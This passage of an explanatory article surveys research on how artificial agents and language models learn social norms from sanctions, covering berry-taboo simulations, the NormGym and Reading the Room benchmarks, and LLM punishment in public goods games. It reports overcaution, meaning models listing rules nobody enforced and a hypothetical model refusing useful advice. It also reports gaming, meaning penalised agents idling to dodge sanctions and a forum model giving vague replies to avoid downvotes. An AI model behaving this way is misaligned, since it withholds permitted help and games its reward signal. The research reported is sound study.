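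Learning to avoid pink berries is hard because the agent has to work out which of its past actions caused the drop in income. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the 100 steps before the poison acts, the agent usually eats many other berries and meets other agents, any of which could be the cause. The algorithm also discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a loss 100 steps away counts for only about 37 per cent of its value (0.99^100).

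Agents can also fire a beam at one another. With each hit, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In some versions of the game, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour, which the other agents can see but it can't. Hitting a marked agent earns the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark. The experimenters decided which berries were forbidden, but the agents had to discover for themselves that they gained points by shooting marked agents and that eating certain berries led others to shoot them.

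Two years later, the team published a fuller analysis, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. It compares populations of 12 agents under three sets of rules: no taboo, a taboo on pink berries, and a taboo on both pink berries and one harmless colour.

Agents in groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Where pink berries were taboo, an agent that ate one could lose 35 points, almost nine berries' worth, as soon as another agent caught it. These agents quickly came to spend less time poisoned, and after early training their groups earned more than the groups without rules, even though each hit on a marked agent lowered the group's total by a net 20 points.

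A peer sanction can therefore teach an agent to avoid a danger that it can't discover alone. But in this game, an agent that eats a pink berry harms only itself, because berries are plentiful, so the "important" taboo is more like a health warning than a ban on injuring others. Neither taboo tests whether agents can learn to care about someone else's loss.

### What the second taboo added

For part of the training, groups with both a useful taboo and a taboo on a harmless berry earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though the extra taboo meant that agents lost points for eating good food and others spent time shooting them. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations of each kind. The groups with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), though the difference in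 the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. In the other periods, the extra taboo brought no significant gain in earnings.

The order in which the agents learned things explains the advantage.

1. Agents first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, which only cost them points.
2. They then got better at hitting marked ones, so the number of successful punishments rose.
3. Once punishment was reliable, agents learned to avoid the forbidden berries, and punishments became rarer again.

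The second taboo speeds up the middle step. With twice as many forbidden berries, more agents carry marks and the others get more practice at catching them. Chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it ate, whereas agents have to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

To test what each agent had learned, Köster and colleagues put it in an empty room with a single object and measured how quickly it approached. Agents from groups with two taboos shot at a marked agent sooner and had learned more quickly to avoid the pink berry. They also avoided the harmless forbidden berry. Among populations with only the pink taboo, those whose agents punished soonest early on were the least likely to eat pink berries later (correlation −0.86). Among populations with two taboos, the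 link was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.46), perhaps because all of them punished a lot.

The extra taboo also made learning more stable. In the 2020 paper, Köster and colleagues report that some populations with only the pink taboo went back to shooting unmarked agents after largely stopping, while none with two taboos did. The earnings advantage from the extra taboo tended to be larger with more agents, more colours or a slower poison, but the trend was uneven, and the advantage peaked at eight agents, the number in the main experiment.

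These results give a reason to have some harmless rule, but the choice of rule is arbitrary, since a taboo on another colour would have provided the same practice. The results also depend on the 15-point profit. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied this reward and did not show how punishment would arise without it. They also acknowledge that they did not show that harmless rules became common among humans because such rules help groups to learn.

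### Agents that worked out what to punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the experimenters' list of forbidden acts. Their agents learn what to punish from a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent is close enough to shoot another, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts from what an agent sees whether the group would punish.

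The agent then gets a bonus for shooting when its classifier predicts disapproval, and in the main experiments it gets a penalty twice as large for shooting when the classifier doesn't predict it. It gets neither if it doesn't shoot. The classifier resembles a reward model, but it scores how an agent punishes others. The rest of the agent's behavior changes only because the other agents now punish more consistently.

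An invented example shows how this can turn a slight tendency into a rule. Suppose agents fire almost at random early in training and hit 6 per cent of the free riders they meet and 4 per cent of the agents doing useful work, in 1,000 encounters with each. Free riders then make up 60 per cent of the cases in which somebody fired and 49.5 per cent of those in which nobody did. Training gives the two sets of cases equal weight, so the classifier's score for free riders settles at

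0.60 / (0.60 + 0.495) ≈ 0.55

The score for workers is about 0.44. The cut-off is 0.5, so agents now gain by shooting free riders and lose by shooting workers. The gap in punishment widens, and the next batch of data makes the classifier more certain. If the first shots had happened to hit workers more often, the same process would have produced a rule against working.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In one, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and a colour grows faster the more patches it occupies. Everyone benefits if a single colour takes over, but planting takes time away from eating. Agents also disagree about the colour, because half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. In the other game, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

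On average, groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learners. The gain came from directing punishment at free riders and at agents who worked against the common choice, since these groups didn't punish less. Enforcing a norm was useful here because agents do better when they settle on almost any colour than when they work against each other.

Some groups settled on blue, which nobody prefers. If all the berries are red, half the agents get 2 units of reward per berry and the rest get 1. If all are blue, everyone gets 1. A complete switch to red would leave nobody worse off, but other agents would punish the first ones to plant red. This is a simulated case of the theorem that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

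The agents could also punish for selfish reasons, since shooting a rival is a way to get its berries. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first norm the classifier learned may have been simply to fire at anyone who might compete for a visible berry. In the public record, such shots look the same as disapproval, just as the insecticide seller's downvotes look like any others in the gardening forum's vote count.

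### Why the classifier had to stop learning

In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it keep training in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish why but offer two explanations.

One explanation is that when nearly everyone cooperates, few free riders are left to shoot. Agents still fire at random now and then, and most of these shots hit cooperators. The classifier may then learn to label cooperation as behaviour the group disapproves of. This would produce something like antisocial punishment without revenge, rivalry or resentment. The other explanation is that the network loses its ability to classify free riding once it becomes rare, which allows free riding to return.

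Both explanations matter to anyone who keeps retraining a model on a community's reactions. If the gardening model stops recommending mixing bleach and vinegar, complaints about chlorine gas will disappear from the new data. An engineer who trains only on recent votes would then have only the sanctions for Latin names and members' accidental downvotes.

Freezing the classifier avoids this but also freezes the norm, so the group keeps enforcing it after circumstances change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar objection to robots that learn social norms from texts such as children's stories, because a story written 20 years ago may teach parenting norms that people have since abandoned.

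In the later paper *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer rules without any sanctions by watching experienced agents, then comply with them. This separates knowing what a norm requires from having a motive to follow it. For the berry eaters, the loss of 35 points provides both the knowledge and the motive, so an agent can't learn that a berry is forbidden without also learning that eating it loses points.

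### Whether sanctions are all there is to a norm

Joel Leibo, who worked on both berry projects, has since worked with other researchers on a theory of human norms that still emphasizes sanctions but no longer treats them as rewards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people act much as a language model continues a text, by working out what someone like them would do in a situation like this. In this theory, a sanction is information that changes what a person is likely to do next. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, you don't punish the prime minister, but your friend learns what people expect of someone in that office.

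The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and recall, from implicit ones, which have become habits through repetition. Leibo and colleagues compare explicit norms to text in a language model's prompt and implicit norms to its parameters. They argue that implicit norms change through repetition, and that good arguments are no better than bad ones at changing them. If this is also true of language models, training the model on the forum's votes would build the members' reactions into its parameters, where an argument might not change them. If the engineer instead let the model read the members' complaints, it could weigh them against other considerations.

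On this theory, the taboo on the harmless berry is as much a norm as the taboo on the poisonous one, because the group punishes violations of both. Leibo and colleagues also argued in 2024 that appropriateness is a better guide for AI than alignment with a single set of values. Discussion won't remove a society's deep disagreements, but shared customs keep the society stable by helping to prevent and settle conflicts. Choosing one set of values for an AI system may mean one group imposes its values on the rest. A system that follows local norms can at least fit in with people who disagree about what is good.

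Following rules without understanding them can also be useful. Köster and colleagues mention groups in Latin America who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash makes niacin available to the body and so helps prevent pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. Most people in these groups can't explain why they add it, and they might leave it out if they followed only the rules they could justify.

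### Taboos and injuries

The opposing view is that an agent unable to tell a taboo from an injury lacks something essential to morality, however well it behaves. An injury leaves somebody worse off even if nobody objects, but an agent that learns only from objections has no reason to treat it differently from a broken taboo.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between moral and conventional rules. Conventional rules depend on what a group or an authority has decided, so wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school allowed it. Moral rules are supposed to hold regardless, so hitting a classmate would still be wrong if the teacher gave permission. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly describes people as following social norms provided that others do so or approve, but often considering moral norms unconditional.

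But people don't apply this distinction consistently. The article *the rules we live by*, from the Munich research centre CAS LMU, points out that children and adults judge stealing, a standard example of a moral wrong, less harshly when the thief is an authority figure. Children also judge peers who don't conform to gender norms more negatively than those who do, which suggests that they can give a convention more weight than the moral concerns at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that researchers still disagree about how to divide norms into kinds and which division is most useful.

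This evidence counts against the idea that every human mind sorts rules neatly into two kinds, but it does not show that the difference between injuring people and offending them is unreal. A theft by an authority figure still leaves the victim with less, even if onlookers are lenient about it. The objection to agents that learn only from sanctions therefore needs only the weaker claim that a good agent should take account of losses the group overlooks, and doesn't depend on a sharp psychological boundary.

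Leibo and colleagues write that some norms have harmful material consequences. That claim requires a measure of harm that doesn't come from the norm's own sanctions. Their definition can explain why a group enforces a rule, but it gives no reason to think the rule deserves to be followed. The two positions therefore conflict only when someone treats fitting in as enough for good conduct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend harmless rules, but their position is closer to the opposing view than that might suggest. They argue that an AI system needs to distinguish harmless rules from rules that prevent harm. Otherwise, they say, it would expect rules about dangerous driving to vary between places as much as dress codes do. And when it couldn't follow every rule, it would compromise on all of them equally instead of giving up the harmless ones first.

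The second mistake could happen on the gardening forum. "Hemlock" is the common name of both a deadly herb and a conifer. If a member asks whether hemlock is safe to handle, the clearest answer uses the Latin names, *Conium* and *Tsuga*, even though forum members dislike Latin names. A model that understood why each rule mattered would use them, but one that knew only how many votes it would lose for breaking each rule might leave them out.

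The experimenters could run a similar test on the berry agents by lifting both taboos and letting training continue. An agent that understood that pink berries are poisonous would go back to eating the harmless berry but still avoid the pink one. Since agents in groups without rules never learned to avoid pink berries, the agents trained with taboos would probably go back to eating both over time.

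### From berry eaters to language models

A berry agent starts with random parameters and learns only from coloured pixels and points. It can't learn that poison is harmful, or that a taboo may be a mere custom, until its rewards reflect the difference. A language model has been trained on text about both before anyone sanctions it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that has to decide what to throw away. A language model has already learned that a mobile phone is more likely than a sweet wrapper to belong to someone, without needing rewards to teach it.

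The berry experiments therefore don't show whether a language model would confuse breaking a harmless taboo with doing harm. They do show that an agent can't learn the difference from the punishment alone, because the penalty is 35 points for eating either forbidden berry. A language model that treats the two differently must be using something else, such as what it has read or the consequences it can observe.

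A model may be able to explain that Latin names hurt nobody and still learn through training to avoid them as thoroughly as it avoids telling people to mix bleach with vinegar. The simulations offer no evidence on whether a model would keep using what it knows, because the simulated agents had no such knowledge.

The benefits of harmless rules may not carry over to language models either. The berry agents needed practice at aiming a beam and chasing a target, whereas a language model can already write a complaint or cast a vote. A model might still learn from a harmless rule whether a group enforces its rules, as in the 2018 simulation, but this would help only if the model were unsure about enforcement and the rule took little effort to follow. Köster and colleagues also caution that populations of 12 agents are too small to represent human societies and that nobody has tested whether the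 results hold for larger ones. Researchers have since tested language models by placing them in groups whose rules they have to discover.

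## Language models as newcomers in groups with hidden rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new employee at a care home who has to learn where to walk without disturbing the residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel. Nobody has written these rules down, so the employee learns them by watching others and noticing disapproval. Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues call this ability normative competence. An agent with it can detect sanctions, connect them with the behaviour that caused them, and adjust both its own conduct and how it sanctions others.

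NormGym uses 50 arbitrary rules because language models have been trained on text about most familiar customs, and a test that used those customs would mostly measure recall. In its main tests, the model's parameters don't change. Sanctions are part of the model's input, and whatever it learns is in its notes and its record of recent events. In the gardening example, by contrast, the engineer turns votes into a reward that changes the parameters. The main tests therefore show what a model can infer from sanctions during a session, not what it would learn if it were trained on them.

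### Fifty arbitrary rules

The newcomer is one of six to ten agents in a café drawn as a grid. At each step it moves one square or waits. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair and then leave by a door, earning 10 points for each. If it breaks the hidden rule, it loses 20 points, and a red X that everyone can see marks it for one step. Simple programs control the other agents. All but one follow the rule, and the exception gives the newcomer a chance to see sanctions without breaking the rule.

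At every step the newcomer also writes down its best guess at the rule. After 200 steps the researchers freeze this guess and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The model succeeds only if it reaches both goals without ever breaking the rule.

The table gives the success rates in the café for the two best models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol when the researchers told it the rule.

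| Kind of rule | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go (12 rules) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| How or when they may move (11) | Never move on three turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| How they queue (16) | Form a line that bends to the left | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Who gets what (11) | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
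| All 50 rules | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0 per cent of episodes, and none of the four smaller models with downloadable weights succeeded in more than 3.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals if we ignore violations, so getting around the café wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled once it knew the rule, which suggests that most of its failures came from not finding the rule. What the two best models learned carried over well to unfamiliar places, where their success rates were only three or four percentage points lower.

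The human score of 88.0 per cent is the average of the best performance on each rule, so it overstates how well an ordinary person would do. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule. The researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. The other scores are for particular models, and newer ones may do better.

NormGym's points also illustrate the difference between harm and deviance. An agent that bumps into another and pushes it aside loses 5 points, while one that breaks an arbitrary rule loses 20. A model trying only to maximize its score would therefore push another agent aside rather than leave by the wrong door.

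### Learning mainly from one's own violations

Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score how closely each of the models' written guesses matched the true rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of a sample of these scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and very little after that, although the models kept breaking the rule and receiving sanctions.

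The model's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent receive a sanction, and hardly at all after it saw other agents comply. Most human participants reported relying on what they saw others do, or equally on that and their own violations.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of an agent whose shirt was a different colour. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none brought a sanction. Every violation in this world brings one immediately, so a single unpunished move contradicted the guess. The model abandoned the guess only at step 96, when it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

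Limited memory can't fully explain this. The model had a detailed record of only its last ten steps, plus a few earlier sanctions, but at that rate any ten steps contained about 30 of the contradicting moves. The format of the evidence may partly explain why the model learned more from its own sanctions than from other agents'. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt described the model's own sanctions in words but showed other agents' sanctions as red marks in a picture. A model that handles text better than pictures would then learn more from its own mistakes.

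A newcomer that learns mainly from being sanctioned itself usually has to break a rule before it can learn it. It loses only a few points if the rule is arbitrary, but somebody may get hurt if the rule prevents harm. The gardening model would have to recommend bleach and vinegar itself, even if it had already seen members report someone else for the same advice.

The models also wrote down rules that nobody enforced. Claude Opus 5's final guesses often listed four or more rules. Of the rules it listed, 43 per cent had no basis in the true rule and another 29 per cent repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly correct.

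NormGym's success rate barely reflects these extra rules, because a model that avoids too much still succeeds if it reaches both goals. Sanctions wouldn't correct them either, because members can't downvote a reply that the model never writes. If the gardening model wrongly concluded from a few downvotes that it should never mention chemicals, it would stop giving useful advice about them.

### Habits that nobody enforces

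A newcomer can also go wrong by copying what it sees. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies this in small groups of language models that discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Hadfield also co-wrote this paper, so the two experiments share an idea of a norm. Two members follow a hidden rule and share their reasoning only with others who follow it. A newcomer that breaks the rule gets the reply "No response." The newcomer has a reason to learn the rule, because it answers more questions correctly when it can read their reasoning.

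The 48 rules concern the form of a message. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another exactly three paragraphs, and another the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". The group discusses 50 questions. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the session goes on.

A newcomer that had only a memory of recent discussions rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a strong model, a version of Claude Sonnet. Its instructions didn't mention that a rule might exist and only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage. The test therefore measured whether the model would suspect a rule as well as whether it could identify one.

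Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's message to fit the group's rule. They tried four versions:

- **Direct Edit:** the model reads transcripts of the members' discussions and makes the newcomer's message consistent with them, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit:** the model first describes the rule in words and then rewrites the message to follow it.
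- **Contrastive:** the model compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones and looks for what separates them.
- **Theory of Mind:** the model estimates what each member takes the rule to be and uses these estimates to revise its own guess.

The modules helped, but results varied widely with the model, the module and the type of rule. Messages followed the rule 69 per cent of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the rewriting, but only about 35 per cent of the time with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best of the four modules, at 61 per cent. The average was 61 per cent for rules that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, and 17 per cent for rules that required an exact count.

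Compliance sometimes differed sharply between equally complicated rules. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but less than 2 per cent of the time when the word was "zorbax". A model that had learned how the group's sanctions worked should have followed both rules at more similar rates.

In another test, the members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The combinations of module and model that followed the rule best also copied the habits most, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. In one group the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The rewriting model's description said every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another group the rule was to include a star, but the model's description mentioned only "velmish".

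Some of this copying follows from the instructions. Direct Edit tells the model to match the patterns in the members' messages and shows it no rejected ones, so the model can't learn from sanctions that a habit is optional. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which Wynn and colleagues designed to take sanctions into account, still copied, though somewhat less.

A newcomer could separate the rule from the habits by experimenting. Suppose the members accept a message that contains a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish". The newcomer can leave out a different one of these items each time. If a message gets "No response.", the missing item is the one the rule requires, and finding it takes four messages at most. None of the four modules plans tests like this. They look for what the members' messages have in common or how they differ from the newcomer's, and many of these differences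 have nothing to do with the rule.

Wynn and colleagues also made copying take up much of the newcomer's message. They limited its messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and used up the space they needed for the answer and the rule. This is plausible, but they infer the copying from these falls, which could have other causes, such as difficulty fitting everything into 200 words.

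Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are rules. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer of these actions when they lost something by copying. The models didn't seem to adjust this way.

### Why a similar test gave a different result

NormGym also tested whether a model would mistake a habit for a rule, and this time imitation didn't explain the model's success. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had always followed and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never brought a sanction, such as waiting after each move. The model succeeded every time with six of the rules, and it never identified the habit as the rule. It did worse with the other two, which forbade agents to use a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and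 giving way.

The two experiments differ in how much a sanction reveals. In NormGym, a red X follows a single move, so the newcomer knows roughly what caused it. In the other experiment, "No response." follows a whole message and is usually a reaction to something the message lacks, so the newcomer has to work out which of many possible omissions caused the refusal. A downvote on a long forum reply is similarly ambiguous, because it could be a reaction to the advice, the tone or the Latin names.

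GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than those that rewrote the messages in the other experiment, and it had already mastered the eight rules. The test shows that it hadn't succeeded with most of them just by copying. The test can't show how the model would treat a habit while still unsure of the rule, when it has the most reason to copy. The unsupported rules in its other guesses suggest that the model often fails to separate what a group enforces from what the model merely sees.

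### Training the parameters

Training did change a model's parameters in two further NormGym experiments. One tested whether practice could make a model better at discovering rules. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. They rewarded it for correct answers to exercises based on the game. In some exercises it had to choose a permitted move that made good progress, and in others it had to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule.

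Training on both kinds of exercise together worked best. The model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 83.6 per cent. But when it had to discover and follow a new rule in the full game, its success rate rose only from 0.0 to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes). Its guesses still hardly changed after it saw what other agents did. It had learned to answer questions about the evidence but not to use it during the game. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

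The other experiment is closer to the engineer's plan for the forum, because the sanctions were part of the reward. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train simple networks from scratch, one for each rule, for a million steps. They tried two designs and trained each with and without penalties for violations and collisions. The table shows the results in the café.

| Network design | Penalties | Goals reached | Both goals reached without a violation |
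|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | No | 100% | 6.7% |
| Simpler | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| With a component for processing the map | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| With a component for processing the map | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties made the networks much less useful and only slightly better at reaching their goals without breaking the rule. With penalties, both designs waited on about 55 per cent of steps and stayed still throughout about one episode in five. They could have earned more, almost 20 points, by finishing the task without a violation, but standing still avoids most penalties and is much easier to learn than a hidden rule.

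A forum model trained on downvotes could find a similar shortcut by giving replies too vague for anyone to object to. Downvotes would fall, and an engineer who looked only at downvotes would think the model had learned the rules. NormGym's measure avoids this mistake because it also requires the agent to finish its task.

### Whether language models punish harm

Normative competence includes sanctioning others, which the newcomers in these two experiments could not do. The behavior that language models punish matters in any group that includes them. For example, an agent trained on reactions from MoltBook, the forum for AI agents, would get its reward signal from other models.

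In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven copies of the same model in a 15-round public goods game. Before each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could spend on punishment or reward. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each one spent on reward gave the target 1.

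In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every model rewarded more than it punished. GPT-4o gave rewards almost exclusively, and even the most punitive version of OpenAI's o3-mini gave only 0.88 punishments per reward. Models could still cooperate with little punishment. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, about the same as the people in the earlier experiment (18.3), with only 0.06 punishments per reward.

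Other models cooperated poorly. Copies of o1-mini, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases and usually chose the group without sanctions. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons the models gave for their decisions. Among the models that became more cooperative over time, about 31 per cent of the explanations for sanctions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. This might help explain why these models punished so little, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision.

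The ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show whether the sanctions followed harm. Rewards given to the members who contributed the most could teach a learner to contribute, just as fines can. To judge either signal, we need to know how the sanctions changed with the target's contribution.

Models may also have read about games like this one. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, warn that a game with clearly stated payoffs may draw out behaviour memorised in training. Their agents share a resource that can run out, but are not told how their actions affect their payoffs. The agents vote on a rule for using the resource and decide whom to punish. Even in this setting, the models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

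### Six model sizes in the sixteen-city game

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) measured whom models punished. It used the rules of the sixteen-city game, including its price for deduction points, and each group consisted of four copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

For each size, Teo estimates how much a player's punishment changed with each extra token the player contributed. This number should be negative if punishment follows harm, and a positive number means that players who gave more received more punishment. The last column shows how much the option to punish changed contributions in the final round.

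| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in punishment per extra token, all rounds | The same, first round only | Effect on final contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.07 | +0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | +0.62 | +1.41 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 | +0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 | +0.41 | +1.04 | −2.18 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |

Over the whole game, three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. None of the groups contributed more when they could punish, whereas in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, being able to punish raised final contributions by about 15 tokens.

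We can use the earlier calculations to work out what these sanctions would teach the reward-maximising agent. Suppose it joins three copies of one model and the estimates count deduction points from all three. Before any fines, the agent loses 0.6 tokens by contributing an extra token. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the extra token also brings 0.62 more deduction points, which take away another 1.9 tokens. The agent loses about 2.5 tokens in total and learns to keep everything. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the extra token saves it 0.25 points, or 0.75 tokens, so it gains 0.15 tokens overall and learns to contribute.

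On the same assumption, the largest model's sanctions resemble the students'. Andrews estimates that an extra token generally reduced a student's sanctions from three groupmates by a total of 0.15 to 0.30 points.

Revenge doesn't seem to explain why some models punished high contributors. The amount of punishment a model received in one round barely correlated with the amount it gave in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12). The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Teo suggests that models like these react to the most conspicuous contributor. The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation, because it punished low contributors more in the first round.

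A simpler explanation is that some of the models didn't understand the task. The prompt lists what each member put in the pot and asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A small model might write larger numbers next to larger contributions. This would look like hostility to generous players without reflecting any rule or motive, and the estimates can't distinguish it from real hostility.

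The evidence is also limited because the paper is a working draft by a single author and covers one family of models. The paper's detailed comparison with human contributions uses only data from St Gallen, so it doesn't reproduce the differences between the 16 cities. Whenever the program couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded no punishment. Teo argues that this has little effect on the estimates of whom the models punished, but it could distort them if unreadable answers were more common at some contribution levels than at others.

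The estimates also changed considerably depending on whether the prompt called the same sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". Teo therefore treats the results about whom the models punished as a secondary finding that other researchers need to replicate. An engineer using models' sanctions as a reward signal couldn't assume that they correspond to harm without checking this for the particular model and exact prompt wording.

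## Language models trained on votes, acceptance and thumbs

In most experiments so far, researchers invented the rules or the payoffs. Developers have also trained language models on the reactions of real communities and users, which is closer to what the gardening engineer plans to do.

Some communities can't easily supply the comparisons that a reward model needs. They may be unable to pay people to judge replies, and in an eating disorder support group, the judging itself could cause distress. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes learning from what such communities already accept. Members answer, share and build on some contributions and ignore others, and moderators remove a few. The method scores a new reply highly if it resembles replies that the community has accepted in similar situations.

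### Closeness to accepted replies as the reward

The method has four steps.

1. A program converts every post and reply in the community's archive into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, like points on a map.
2. For a new post, the program finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the replies to them.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how densely those earlier replies cluster around it.
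4. It takes two candidates, labels the one in the denser region as preferred, and trains the language model on many such pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model from the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

The density in the third step is an average over the earlier replies:

density = average of e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the candidate to one earlier reply, and σ sets how quickly that reply's contribution falls with distance. An earlier reply in the same place as the candidate adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of σ adds 0.61, and one at 3σ adds 0.01. A candidate that lies σ from half the earlier replies and 3σ from the rest therefore averages 0.31 per earlier reply, while one that lies 2σ from all of them averages 0.14. The score favors a candidate that belongs to one of the usual groups of replies over one that falls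 between them.

This reward is designed to measure how typical a reply is. If most replies about greenfly on the gardening forum recommend spraying, another reply that recommends spraying falls in a dense region and scores higher than a warning about bees, which falls further out. The formula doesn't measure what happens to the bees. An engineer can tell from the formula, without testing any replies, that the method penalises harmless but unusual ones.

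### Agreement with Reddit votes

Gerard and Volkova checked the score against Reddit data, where each item has two replies to the same post and the members' votes. In seven communities, they calculated the density without using the votes, then counted how often members preferred the denser reply. Guessing would give 0.50. The last column shows the result for a reward model trained on human preferences.

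| Community | Density among replies to similar posts | Density among 1,000 random replies | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| r/AskHR | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| r/AskBaking | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| r/AskCulinary | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

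The density score agreed with the votes in 57 to 72 per cent of cases, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for the reward model. The density score did better when it used only replies to similar posts, so what counts as typical depends on the question. The figures for r/AskHistorians and r/AskSocialScience come from fewer than 200 test pairs each, so chance alone could move them by about seven percentage points either way.

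The earlier replies that determined the density in this test included both the winner and the loser of each pair, so the score reflected what people usually write in such threads, not what members had approved of. The test found that Reddit users, given two replies, tend to prefer the more typical one.

Members may vote down some untypical replies because they are confused or off-topic, not because they are different. Agreement between density and votes was higher where the vote was more lopsided (a rank correlation of 0.48 across the communities and 0.90 in r/AskScienceFiction). Gerard and Volkova take this as a sign that density captures a community's judgement, but the lopsided votes may include more cases where one reply was plainly bad.

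They then trained a small language model on pairs chosen by density. On held-out pairs, it recovered much of the accuracy of the same model trained on votes.

### Eating-disorder and conflict forums

The main application was to four communities without such comparisons. Three were eating-disorder support communities, on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Gerard and Volkova prepared their data with clinical experts. The fourth documented a conflict on VKontakte, a Russian-language social network.

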